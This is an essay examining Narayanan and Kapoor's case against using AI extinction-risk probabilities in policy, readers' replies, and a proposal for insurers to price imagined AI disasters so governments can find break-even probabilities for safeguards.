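Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so, and nobody can justify these estimates. There are no similar past events to base them on. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. A good record of forecasting elections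 or wars also doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction.

The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. If a policy were worth adopting only when that probability exceeded 1%, the decision would depend on who was asked.

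Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and some scoring rules heavily penalize forecasters when something they called nearly impossible happens. They also argue that nobody could detect the exaggeration. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

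That calculation compares overall scores on separate sets of questions, which hides the difference between the forecasters. Checking only the low forecasts is much easier. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates would lead to that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 the same way would take about 30,000 events. The harder problem is the lack of similar cases. Forecasts about AI have so far been wrong in both directions, so they don't establish that estimates of extinction risk are too high.

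Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower than their essay's title might suggest. They accept such forecasts in academic research and private decisions, and they support forecasting benchmark scores and economic effects. They object because evidence is lacking, which could change, and not because they reject in principle giving unique events a probability. The objection applies less to models of ransomware, which can draw on data about real attackers, victims and payments.

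They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. If it rejects the $1 billion safeguard because of its cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Requiring policies to help even at negligible risk would also rule out a $10 million safeguard against the same loss, even though that safeguard would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.01%.

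Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already includes guesses about what people will do to prevent it, so even a better forecast wouldn't tell a government how much a policy would change the risk. If everyone expected a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid to succeed, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible mistake. To estimate a policy's effect, forecasters would have to give one probability with the policy and another without it. For AI, even defining what the risk would be without safety work is hard, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

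Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus also replied to the essay, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for events that settle within a few years, and the resulting track records give policymakers some basis for choosing whom to consult about other events.

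### Pricing a disaster without its probability

Estimating the loss from a disaster may be easier than estimating its probability. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the U.S. government describe an imaginary AI disaster each year and have insurers calculate what it would cost.

The U.S. Treasury already does this for terrorism. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the exact location of the crash and how long the cloud service is down. Insurers then work out their losses and how much the government would have to pay under its terrorism insurance programme. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

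Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers have the staff, data and financial incentives to estimate losses carefully, and that writing the scenarios would itself reveal weaknesses. They also expect the exercise to discourage exaggerated fears because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible disasters. That is doubtful, since the insurers would price whatever scenario the government chose, even an implausible one.

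The losses would also be uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could trigger other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than an attack on one city. Hundreds of insurers might still make the same mistake if they used the same software. A commenter objected that insurers have already refused to cover AI risks because they can't quantify them. But the exercise wouldn't require insurers to sell cover, and a rough loss estimate would be useful to a government.

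A government could use an estimate of a disaster's losses to calculate how likely the disaster must be to justify the cost of a safeguard. In one scenario of a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that prevented an AI disaster of that size would be worth buying if the disaster's probability were above about 0.42%. Experts would then only have to judge whether the risk is above that figure, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. If the loss estimate covered only insured losses, the break-even probability would be lower.
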